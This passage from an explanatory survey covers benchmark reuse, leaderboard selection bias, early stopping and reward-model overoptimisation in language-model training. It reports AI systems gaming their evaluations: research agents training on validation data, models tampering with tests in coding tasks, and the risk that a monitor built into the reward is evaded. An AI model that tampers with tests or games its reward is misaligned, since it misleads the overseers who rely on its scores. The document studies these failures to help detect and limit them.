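The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as best. Benchmarks for language models often report separate scores for mathematics, translation, safety and other tasks, so many submissions can set a record on something. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that using multiple scores can remove most of the protection. With one score, the amount of hidden data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If users may weight the scores as they like, the amount needed can grow with the square root of the number of submissions once the number of criteria exceeds a multiple of that logarithm. Going from 1,000 to a million submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

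To test this, they adapted the boosting attack to the published results of four benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for choosing which of two language models answered each question, and the final submission took a majority vote among the rules that had looked good. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. The table shows how often the final submission ranked first on the reused test but not on data the attack had not used.

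| Benchmark | Task scores shown | Only overall records shown |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |

The right-hand column also shows that reporting only records is not enough without a margin. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with overall records, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores. Their remedy, the Frontier Ladder, retains a new set of scores only if it is clearly better under some weighting, and adds noise to both that decision and the scores. It still needs much more hidden data as the number of criteria grows. They did not establish how often developers who are not mounting an attack run into this problem.

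A participant in a 2023 contest to predict brain activity also warned on its forum that separate scores for each brain region let entrants overfit the hidden data (huze, 2023, *The Algonauts Project 2023*). Proposed fixes included using a second test set only once and no longer showing the regional scores.

### Does ordinary use cause much overfitting?

Older studies found little sign of overfitting to benchmarks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by following the original procedures. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, report that accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10. But the models kept roughly the same order, and improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. If researchers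 had mainly been fitting accidents of the old tests, later gains should have shrunk or disappeared. Accuracy probably fell because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and also found little overfitting.

One possible reason is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions test far fewer than a thousand separate ideas. Blum and Hardt add that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

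Fregonara and colleagues measured how much developers gain from a common practice that textbooks forbid, choosing hyperparameters on the test set. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. The researchers trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test. On CIFAR-10, choosing on the test gained nothing in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. On a language benchmark that tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, it gained nothing in 13% of runs. In 20 of 24 combinations of model type and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings hardly changed as long as everyone chose settings the same way,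 but a developer who used the test while others did not would have an unfair advantage.

That experiment resembles picking the best of 30 guesses. Its settings were chosen at random, without regard to earlier scores, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of adaptive use.

Bertran and colleagues tested a real feedback loop in which AI agents did machine-learning research on eight datasets. The agents could see validation scores but not the validation data, and they showed no overfitting in runs of up to several hundred attempts. When the researchers replaced the scores with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", the agents found models that were as good or slightly better. Coarse feedback therefore did not harm the results, but the experiment could not show whether it prevents overfitting, because the agents did not overfit even with full scores.

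The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder could prevent this, since both assume the validation data stay hidden.

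Public examples of leaderboards that use either method are hard to find. Kaggle mainly limited how often people could submit and decided the final ranking on a separate part of the test set. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* describes a contest in which each team may choose up to two submissions for a final test on freshly generated cases. Testing once on fresh data is simpler than giving noisy feedback, and it takes little work when a computer can generate new cases. Noisy or coarse feedback makes more sense when new data are scarce, as with records of a rare disease.

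### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Commercial leaderboards give developers stronger reasons to exploit chance. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and rates each model by their votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some companies could test variants privately and publish only the best result, and counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

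LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that ratings of 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18/22) for the same model differ only by statistical noise. But a company that may publish the higher rating benefits from that noise. If ±27 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 14 points, and the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would on average be rated about 28 points too high.

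Adding noise to these ratings would make the problem worse, because the expected gain from picking the highest one increases with the noise. Limiting the number of variants works better. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing at most three at a time and permanently publishing every result. With three equally good variants, the highest rating would still be about 12 points too high. Rating the chosen variant again using only new votes would remove this bias.

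Rules that Arena (2026) published in April require developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release. Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. This prevents a company from substituting another model, but a company still complies if it tests several variants and releases the one with the luckiest score.

### An accurate score on the wrong test

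Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data from the Arena. As the Arena's share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model that has learned what Arena users ask and like can keep this advantage on new questions from the same users. Thresholdout and the Ladder would correctly report it as an improvement, because they only keep the reported score on a hidden sample close to the model's true score on the population the sample came from.

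Whether the improvement is genuine depends on what the leaderboard should measure. The Arena's operators, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, say that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. If so, neither more votes nor coarser feedback will correct the ranking, and the organiser would need a second measure, such as expert checks on whether the winning answers are true.

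## How does early stopping work in training, and what can it miss?

Ordinary early stopping relies on validation loss, the average error on data that the developer keeps out of training. Once a model starts to overfit, this loss rises while training loss keeps falling.

Validation loss is noisy, so most developers don't stop at the first rise. They set a patience, meaning the number of checks in a row that may pass without a new best result. They also save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, whenever it reaches a new best. Suppose the patience is two and the checks give these losses:

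| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Check 5 is worse than check 4, but check 6 sets a new best and the count starts again. Checks 7 and 8 fail to beat it, so training ends and the developer keeps the model from check 6. With a patience of one, training would have ended at check 5, before the best model appeared. In *Early Stopping – But When?* (1998), Lutz Prechelt compared many stopping rules and found that slower ones reduced the error by about 4% on average but took about four times as long.

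The saved checkpoint protects the model's quality. Stopping at check 8 mainly saves computing time, since a developer who trained to the end and then went back to the checkpoint from check 6 would have the same model.

### Why a few steps act like a penalty on large weights

For linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs, one can work out the effect of stopping exactly. Suppose training starts with every weight at zero and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, with step size η. After a suitable change of axes, each weight changes independently of the others. For one such weight, let λ measure how much the training inputs vary along its axis, and let ŵ be the value that fits the training data best. Each step closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining distance to ŵ, so after t steps the weight is

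w = [1 − (1 − ηλ)^t] ŵ.

The usual penalty on large weights, known as ridge regression, adds (a/2)w² to the error. The best weight is then

w = [λ / (λ + a)] ŵ.

When λ is small, the first bracket is roughly ηtλ and the second is roughly λ/a. Training for t steps therefore resembles a penalty of a = 1/(ηt), which weakens as training goes on. The table uses η = 0.1 and gives each weight as a share of ŵ.

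| λ | After 10 steps | With a penalty of a = 1 | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 83% | 100% |
| 1 | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 63% |

This protects against chance error because the small values of λ belong to directions in which the training inputs barely vary. The data contain little evidence about the weights along those directions, so their best-fitting values are mostly noise, and both methods keep them close to zero.

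However, the formula depends on how fast the model learns something, which need not be related to whether it serves the true goal. Suppose a reward favours both confident wording, which varies a great deal between answers (λ = 1), and factual accuracy, which varies much less (λ = 0.01). After ten steps, the model has learned 65% of the confident wording and 1% of the accuracy. Stopping there would keep most of the exploit and lose nearly all the real improvement. Early stopping can limit the damage from a wrong target only if the model learns the exploit later than the things the designer wants.

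### When improvement comes late

A patience rule can end training before a model that has stopped improving starts to improve again. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test error of some large networks fell, rose and then fell a second time as training continued, especially when some of the training labels were wrong.

Power and colleagues describe a more extreme case in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small network on part of a modular division table. It answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do equally well on the rest of the table. Early stopping with any ordinary patience setting would have ended training long before then. Researchers have seen this effect most clearly on small artificial datasets like this one, so it is a weak reason to abandon early stopping elsewhere.

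Early stopping can also end a run too soon when the reward is flawed. When the checker used by Egashira and colleagues rewarded the "python" trick only 80% of the time, early stopping with a short patience would have ended the smaller model's run before the model began to recover.

### What a validation set cannot show

Validation data expose chance error because the examples are new and the standard used to judge them is sound. New examples do not help if the standard is wrong. In the earlier example, the reward model gave a confident answer 0.58 and a more acceptable one 0.52. If a developer uses the same reward model to score answers to new prompts, confident answers will score higher there too. The validation score then rises along with the training score, so the patience rule never ends the run.

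One commenter in the online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes two levels of proxy. A company fits a reward model to one sample of human judgements, uses it to train a language model on a second set of prompts, and then releases the language model to the public. Testing on fresh prompts checks the step from the second set to the public, but not the step from human judgement to the reward model.

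Some stopping rules use the training reward itself. *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training* (Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta, 2026) reports that when four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained on mathematics problems, 70–80% of the increase in reward came before the curve flattened. The paper's rule ends training when the gain over the last k steps is a small enough share of the total gain. If the reward has risen by 0.40 since the start and by 0.02 over the last k steps, the share is 5%. The rule is meant to save computing time and is reasonable for that purpose, particularly where the reward comes from checking a final answer. But the reward can flatten before the true goal peaks or long after it. In the medical run without dropout, such a rule would have let training continue past the peak in the gold score.

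The developer therefore needs a held-out measure closer to the true goal, such as a panel of experts or the stronger judge in the dropout experiment.

Selecting a checkpoint by a held-out measure optimises that measure a little. A choice among 30 checkpoints can carry at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, of information from the measure into the final model, whereas training draws on many thousands of reward scores. One such choice does little harm beyond making the result look better than it is, as happens when a company publishes the best of several leaderboard variants. The danger grows when a developer redesigns the reward after every run and keeps the changes that raise the held-out score. After a few hundred runs, the held-out measure has become a second proxy, like a heavily used benchmark, and developers need an unused measure to check whether it still tracks the goal.

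### The curves fitted in 2022

Evidence of how the true goal rises and falls during training was largely anecdotal until Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to supply the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

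They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. They expressed the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the loss that builds up as optimisation continues. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the reinforcement learning peak is at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

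The formulas also imply how much a badly timed stop costs.

| KL divergence when training stops | Best-of-n: share of the peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the value at the peak | 75% | 85% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Four times the value at the peak | 0% | 61% |
| Nine times the value at the peak | −300% | −30% |

Stopping too early by a factor of four does less harm than stopping too late by the same factor, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is should err on the side of stopping early.

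A developer could fit the curve to gold scores from early in a run and predict the peak, but the prediction is sensitive to small errors in β. If the true β is 0.4 and the developer estimates 0.36, the predicted peak for reinforcement learning moves from 20 nats to 35. But the curve is flat near the top, so a model stopped at 35 nats would keep 95% of the gain.

Gao and colleagues had good evidence for the best-of-n curve. They chose its form from samples of up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold score well on samples of up to 60,000, about 10 nats. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though one might expect a larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar result, so a safe stopping distance for one method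 can't be used to set one for the other.

The gold model labeled the proxies' training data, so the labels were correct by definition. The gap between proxy and gold scores came from limited data and the limits of small reward models, which makes the experiment closer to ordinary overfitting than most real training is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people's labels may also differ from what people really want, which their setup does not capture.

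### A KL penalty as a form of stopping

Many developers penalise KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. Penalised models settled closer to the starting point than unpenalised ones, so the penalty acted much like early stopping.

A rough calculation shows why. The proxy score in these experiments rose approximately in proportion to d. If the score equals cd and the penalty is bd², the penalised reward is highest at d = c/(2b), and training tends to settle there. To hold the model at d = 4.5 when c = 1.2, the developer would set b to about 0.13. Choosing b well requires knowing where the gold score peaks, as does stopping by hand. The developer must also set the penalty before the run, whereas saved checkpoints allow a choice afterwards.

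The explicit penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The training algorithm also contains a mild built-in penalty on moving too far from the model's recent versions. This penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit one, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its finding that a penalty and early stopping have similar effects may depend heavily on the training settings. The finding surprised one online commenter, who had expected the effects to differ. Another asked whether anyone had measured how similar they were, because it was hard to judge from the plots.

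### What later work confirmed and changed

Some methods train a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve, so these data don't show which of the two applies. The two curves differ greatly in how far the gold score falls when training stops late. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not eliminate the decline and may have made it worse.

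The 2022 experiments also left open how the best stopping distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the limit on KL divergence. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further gain. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which justifies about 4.6 more nats and increases the gain by about a quarter.

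The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gold score was measured on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the data hardly distinguish it from √log M. The pattern also held when random errors changed a third of the labels.

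In Aouad and colleagues' proof, the ideal proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the comparisons. With that proxy, performance on the true goal levels off without ever falling, unlike in the 2022 curves. On this account, a decline occurs because real reward models misjudge unusual answers, and a better-calibrated reward model would make it less critical when training stops. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so nobody has yet tested the rule in reinforcement learning. Their theory, like the earlier work, also assumes that the comparisons reflect the true goal apart from random error. Other researchers have tried to derive the stopping point itself from theory.

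### A stopping rule in a simulator

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared processors. The software periodically tests each model on a downstream task. If a reinforcement-learning job's score falls at two checks in a row, the software ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another customer.

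They compared this with two simpler rules. One stopped every reinforcement-learning job at a fixed point, halfway or 65% of the way through. The other stopped a job when its training loss levelled off.

| Rule | Stopped jobs that were over-optimising | Over-optimising jobs caught | False alarms among other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
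| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The false-alarm figure for the fixed stopping point is, if anything, too low, because the other jobs include some that used different training methods and that the rule never affected. The rule stopped every healthy reinforcement-learning job.

These jobs were simulated, and Zhang and colleagues chose the shapes of the curves. In 60% of the reinforcement-learning jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped. In the other 40%, it kept rising, apart from some noise. A rule based on declines in the score was bound to do well, because declines separated the two groups. The rule based on loss was bound to do badly, because the simulator made the training loss level off at about the same time in both. The results therefore show only that the decline rule works if real runs resemble the simulated ones. Zhang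 and colleagues say the main test still missing is a replay of real training records.

The rule could fail on real scores in ways that the simulation did not cover. The count returns to zero after any check that isn't a decline, so a score that goes 60, 58, 59, 57, 58, 56 never triggers it, even though the model is plainly getting worse. An ordinary patience of two would have ended that run at the third check. The rule can also stop a run too early when scores are flat. If a healthy model has levelled off and each check has independent noise, any three scores in a row have a one in six chance of falling twice. Stopping then does little harm if the model has finished improving, but it loses the later gains if the model was about to improve again.

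In the noise experiments, when the random error in the score had a standard deviation of 0.01, every stopped job was truly over-optimising. At 0.05, 91.3% of stopped jobs were. At 0.12, 81.1% were, and early stopping also missed 30% of the over-optimising jobs. For comparison, the drops themselves ranged from 0.10 to 0.30. Errors that persist from one check to the next would probably cause more false alarms.

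The rule saved only 9.9% of the planned computing time. Checks came after every 15% of the run and the peak came no earlier than 55%, so the second decline could rarely appear before the run was 90% complete. Checking after every 5% raised the saving to 24.1%, and checking after every 30% cut it to 0.7%. A customer who let the job finish and then took the best checkpoint would have got about the same model in every case.

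### Warning signs

Outputs with higher proxy scores tend to be better on the true goal while optimisation is helping, and worse after it has gone too far. A developer who can score some outputs on the true goal can watch for this change by tracking the correlation between the two scores over a recent window. In the first section's example, where the goal is x − x²/20, the correlation over a narrow window turns negative as soon as x passes the peak at 10. The correlation over the whole run so far reaches zero only at x = 20, when the entire gain has been lost. The window therefore has to be short, which makes the estimate noisy.

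In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) calculated this rolling correlation for a model they trained on yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately based the reward on citations, legal jargon and length, not on the answer. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving an answer. The reward encouraged responses longer than the 256-token limit, so most responses were probably cut off before the line that should have contained a yes or no.

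The correlation was near zero for the whole run, so there was no drop for a developer to react to. Sahoo and Shenk computed it only after training, but it would have been more useful beforehand, as a sign that the reward had nothing to do with correctness.

Their measure of the true goal also failed to show most of the damage. It gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The untrained model, with 50% right and 40% wrong, averages 0.10, and the trained model averages about 0.04. Accuracy had fallen by 43 points, but a developer watching this average would have seen it fall by only 0.06, because a model that gives no answers scores almost the same as one that guesses.

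They also tracked the Regret Gap, which is the rise in the proxy minus the rise in the true reward, converted to the proxy's scale. To set the conversion, they assumed that the proxy and the true reward move together during the first tenth of training. In their run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, within that first tenth. The best checkpoint may have been the model they started with. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, but software for this kind of training often reports an average per token, so the figure for a whole response may be much higher. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

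Developers can also watch for signs that don't require the true reward at the time of stopping. In the legal run, the average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, and the share of responses with a proper answer line fell from 90% to 10.9%. A developer could have monitored both with almost no extra effort. A score designed to measure how lawyerly a response looked was of little use. It started at 0.84 out of 1, rose to 0.98 and could go no higher. It also depended mostly on length, which the reward favored too, and a monitor that measures the same features as the proxy will tend to fail along with it.

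Miao and colleagues (2024) introduced the Cluster Separation Index alongside a reward model called *InfoRM* to detect unusual outputs. They train the reward model to compress each response into a small internal representation that keeps mainly what matters for human preferences. In their experiments, over-optimised responses appeared as outliers in this representation, far from the starting model's responses. To calculate the index, they group the trained model's responses into clusters, multiply the number of responses in each cluster by the distance from its centre to the nearest response from the starting model, and add up the results. If 100 responses all lie in clusters at a distance of 0.2, the index is 20. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, it rises to 68.

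A sudden rise in the index is a reason to stop and look, but it does not prove that anything is wrong, since a model that has learned something new and good may also write unfamiliar answers. The index would miss an exploit that the reward model cannot tell apart from ordinary good answers. It needs no gold score during the run, but a developer needs some trusted judgements beforehand to decide how large a rise is alarming.

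Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, monitor the language model's internal states instead. They wrote pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the two versions. They then measured how strongly the model's states pointed in that direction while it learned to solve programming problems in a setting where it could also tamper with the tests. The measure separated tampering from honest attempts with a score of 97, where 50 is chance, while comparable measures for wordiness or formality scored 51 to 57. But it rose together with the tampering, so it detects an exploit that is under way and gives little advance warning. They also built the measure into the training signal, which means training can reward the model for lowering the score by means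 other than honest work.

### Gradual and abrupt exploits

All these methods work better when the decline is slow, as in the smooth 2022 curves and the medical dropout experiment, where the gold score drifted down over hundreds of steps. Other failures are sudden. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt compared reinforcement-learning agents of different capability and found thresholds at which behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply. Those thresholds mostly separate weaker agents from stronger ones, so a stopping distance that was safe for one model may be unsafe for a more capable successor.

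In Wu and Tang's runs, both small models often tried to tamper with the tests during the first ten or so steps, but usually gained nothing from it. They then turned to honest solutions until about step 25, when they began tampering successfully, and tampering soon dominated. The same sequence appeared with five random seeds. To a developer checking at step 20, the problem would have seemed to be resolving itself.

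The tampering returned because the models earned too little reward from solving problems properly. On easier problems, one of the two models kept finding proper solutions and never resumed tampering, while the other solved fewer and did resume it. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, tampering returned sooner. A success rate that stays low on hard problems is therefore itself a warning, and it appears before the exploit does.

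An exploit can seem to appear suddenly even when it grows steadily. Suppose one response in 10,000 uses it at first, and training doubles its odds every five steps.

| Step | Share of responses that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 75 | 77% |
| 100 | 99% |

On a test of a few hundred questions, the exploit's share at step 25 can't be distinguished from noise. If the developer checks every 25 steps and waits for two declines, the run stops at step 75, when the exploit already dominates. Checking every five steps would catch it at about step 50.

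Late detection need not ruin the final model, because the developer can restore the checkpoint from step 25. But restoring it does not undo any effects the model had on real systems during training. The checkpoint is also less clean than its score suggests, because the exploit is already about 32 times as common at step 25 as at the start. If the developer resumes training from there with the same reward, the exploit will take over again within about 50 steps.

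## Can a safe stopping point be calculated without measuring the true goal?

Most of the stopping rules described so far rely on scoring at least a few outputs against the true goal, or with a trusted judge that stands in for it. Several researchers have tried to replace those scores with a calculation. The developer assumes how far wrong the proxy can be, then uses that assumption to calculate a limit on how hard to optimise it. The assumption may be about the angle between the proxy and true rewards, the amount of preference data, or how often the proxy makes extreme errors.

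### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall. They consider environments with a finite number of states and actions. For every state s and action a, a policy has a visit frequency

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the sum runs over time steps t and the discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. The complete list of frequencies places the policy at a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of state and action. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. A reward therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, the direction in which it increases fastest.

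Policies can reach only some points, and these fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in the same state.

Suppose a cleaning robot divides its time between cleaning the open floor, cleaning under the furniture and standing idle. The three shares add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle. The proxy comes from a camera that mostly covers the open floor.

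| | Open floor | Under furniture | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| True reward | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The robot starts with a third of its time on each. If training follows the steepest route up the proxy, the robot first cuts its idling to zero, which leaves 62.5% of its time on the open floor and 37.5% under the furniture. Its policy is now on an edge of the triangle, and the only way to raise the proxy further is to move along that edge, shifting time from the furniture to the open floor. The proxy rises from 0.53 to 0.85 at the edge and 1 at the end. The true reward rises from 0.53 to 0.75 at the edge, then falls to 0.60 at the end.

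Both rewards are higher for cleaning than for idling, so both rise as cleaning replaces idling. Once no idling is left, the only remaining choice raises one reward and lowers the other. In the interior of any such polytope, the steepest route follows the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. The route has to turn each time it meets a boundary, and after a turn it may lower the true reward. A smaller angle between the rewards makes this less likely.

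To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues simulated small environments, including grids, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They calculated the policies directly from a complete description of each environment, so the falls did not come from too little training data. The percentage depends on the proxies and environments they chose and does not estimate how often real reward models fail.

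### The rule and why it works

Their stopping rule needs a limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It also uses the projected proxy reward, which is what remains after removing any part of the reward that is the same for every policy. Training stops before the first step on which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × size of the projected proxy reward.

Suppose the size is 1 and the route has three straight segments, on which the proxy rises by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 per unit of distance. If θ is 30°, the threshold is 0.5, so training stops before the third segment. If θ is 10°, the threshold is about 0.17 and training continues through all three.

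The slope shows how far the route has turned away from the proxy's direction. A slope of 0.4 means an angle of about 66°. The true reward's direction can differ from the proxy's by up to θ, which may add to that angle. If θ = 30°, the angle between the route and the true reward could be as large as 96°, and the true reward falls whenever this angle is above 90°. If θ = 10°, the angle is at most 76°, so the true reward must still be rising.

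Along the steepest route, the slope never increases from one segment to the next. If a later segment were steeper, heading more directly towards its end would have been steeper from the beginning. Once the rule ends training, no later segment could meet the threshold either. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point gives the best worst-case result on the route, where the worst case covers every possible true reward of a given size within θ of the proxy. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round and would end training at the start. The corollary states it correctly.)

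In the robot example, the slope along the edge is 40% of the proxy's size, so any θ above about 23° stops the robot there. The true angle is 47°, so a developer who knew it would have kept the true reward at its peak of 0.75 by stopping there.

But the same proxy scores could also occur if the true rewards were 1, 0.8 and 0. Full optimisation would then give the robot the best possible policy, with a true reward of 1, while stopping at the edge would give 0.925. A developer who knows only that the angle is at most 47° cannot rule out either case, and the rule protects against the worse one.

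### The price of the guarantee

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but on average it produced less true reward than full optimisation. The table gives the results for one of the two training methods, and the other gave similar figures.

| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
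| Grids | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

These averages include cases in which the true reward would never have fallen, so stopping early could only do harm. But even when there was a fall to prevent, the rule often gave less true reward than full optimisation. A line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to those cases suggests that the rule did better only when full optimisation would have lost more than about a fifth of the possible range of true reward. That figure is rough, because the points scatter widely around the line.

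The loss tends to be large when an agent has many options. Suppose it chooses among thousands of options with evenly spaced proxy scores, starting with equal chances for all of them. The steepest route eliminates the lowest-scoring options one by one. When a share f remains, the slope has dropped to f^(3/2) of the proxy's size. The rule ends training when 63% of the options remain if θ = 30°, when 31% remain if θ = 10°, and when about 7% remain even if θ = 1°. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 answers selects far more severely than any of these limits allows.

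Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training objective for finding the policy with the best worst-case reward among all policies, not just those on one route. It rewards movement in the proxy's direction and penalises movement at right angles to it, with a penalty proportional to tan θ. The developer must know θ to use this objective too.

They recommend these methods mainly where avoiding a fall matters more than average performance.

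### How could anyone know the angle?

If θ is too large, the rule only stops training too early, but if θ is smaller than the real angle, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no rule. With θ set at 20°, the robot would pass the edge and finish at 0.60.

In the simulations, the angle was easy to calculate because Karwowski and colleagues had created both rewards. For real systems, they suggest estimating it from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The first method can account for chance error but would miss a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for confident answers. The second requires measuring the true goal, which the calculation was meant to avoid.

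An estimate also has to cover behaviour nobody has seen yet. Before the British offered their bounty, the number of dead cobras might have been a good guide to how many live ones remained. An angle estimated from that period would have been small, but the angle in the theorem would have been much larger because it covers every possible policy, including breeding cobras for the reward.

Two rewards can also have a small angle between them but be unrelated on the choices that matter. For example, half of 100 possible replies to a question might be gibberish. Both rewards give gibberish 0 and each sensible reply either 0.9 or 1.1, but a sensible reply's score under one reward is unrelated to its score under the other. The angle between the rewards is only about 11° because both score gibberish far below sensible replies, yet the proxy is useless for choosing among the sensible ones.

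The rule works well in this case. Once training has eliminated the gibberish, the slope falls to 14% of the proxy's size, which is below the threshold of about 19% at 11°, so training stops. In effect, the developer trusts the proxy only on large differences.

Applying the rule to a language model would be much harder because its states are all the texts it might have written so far, which are too many to list. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating how often the model visits each state from samples of its behaviour, but they warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

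They also sketch a procedure that uses the rule to decide when to collect more information. The developer trains until the rule calls for a stop, obtains a better estimate of the true reward and a smaller θ, and then resumes training. They prove that this reaches the best policy if the estimates become accurate enough, but they report no experiments with it. The procedure still requires measuring the true goal, though it could concentrate those measurements at the points where the proxy is no longer reliable.

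### A limit set by the amount of data

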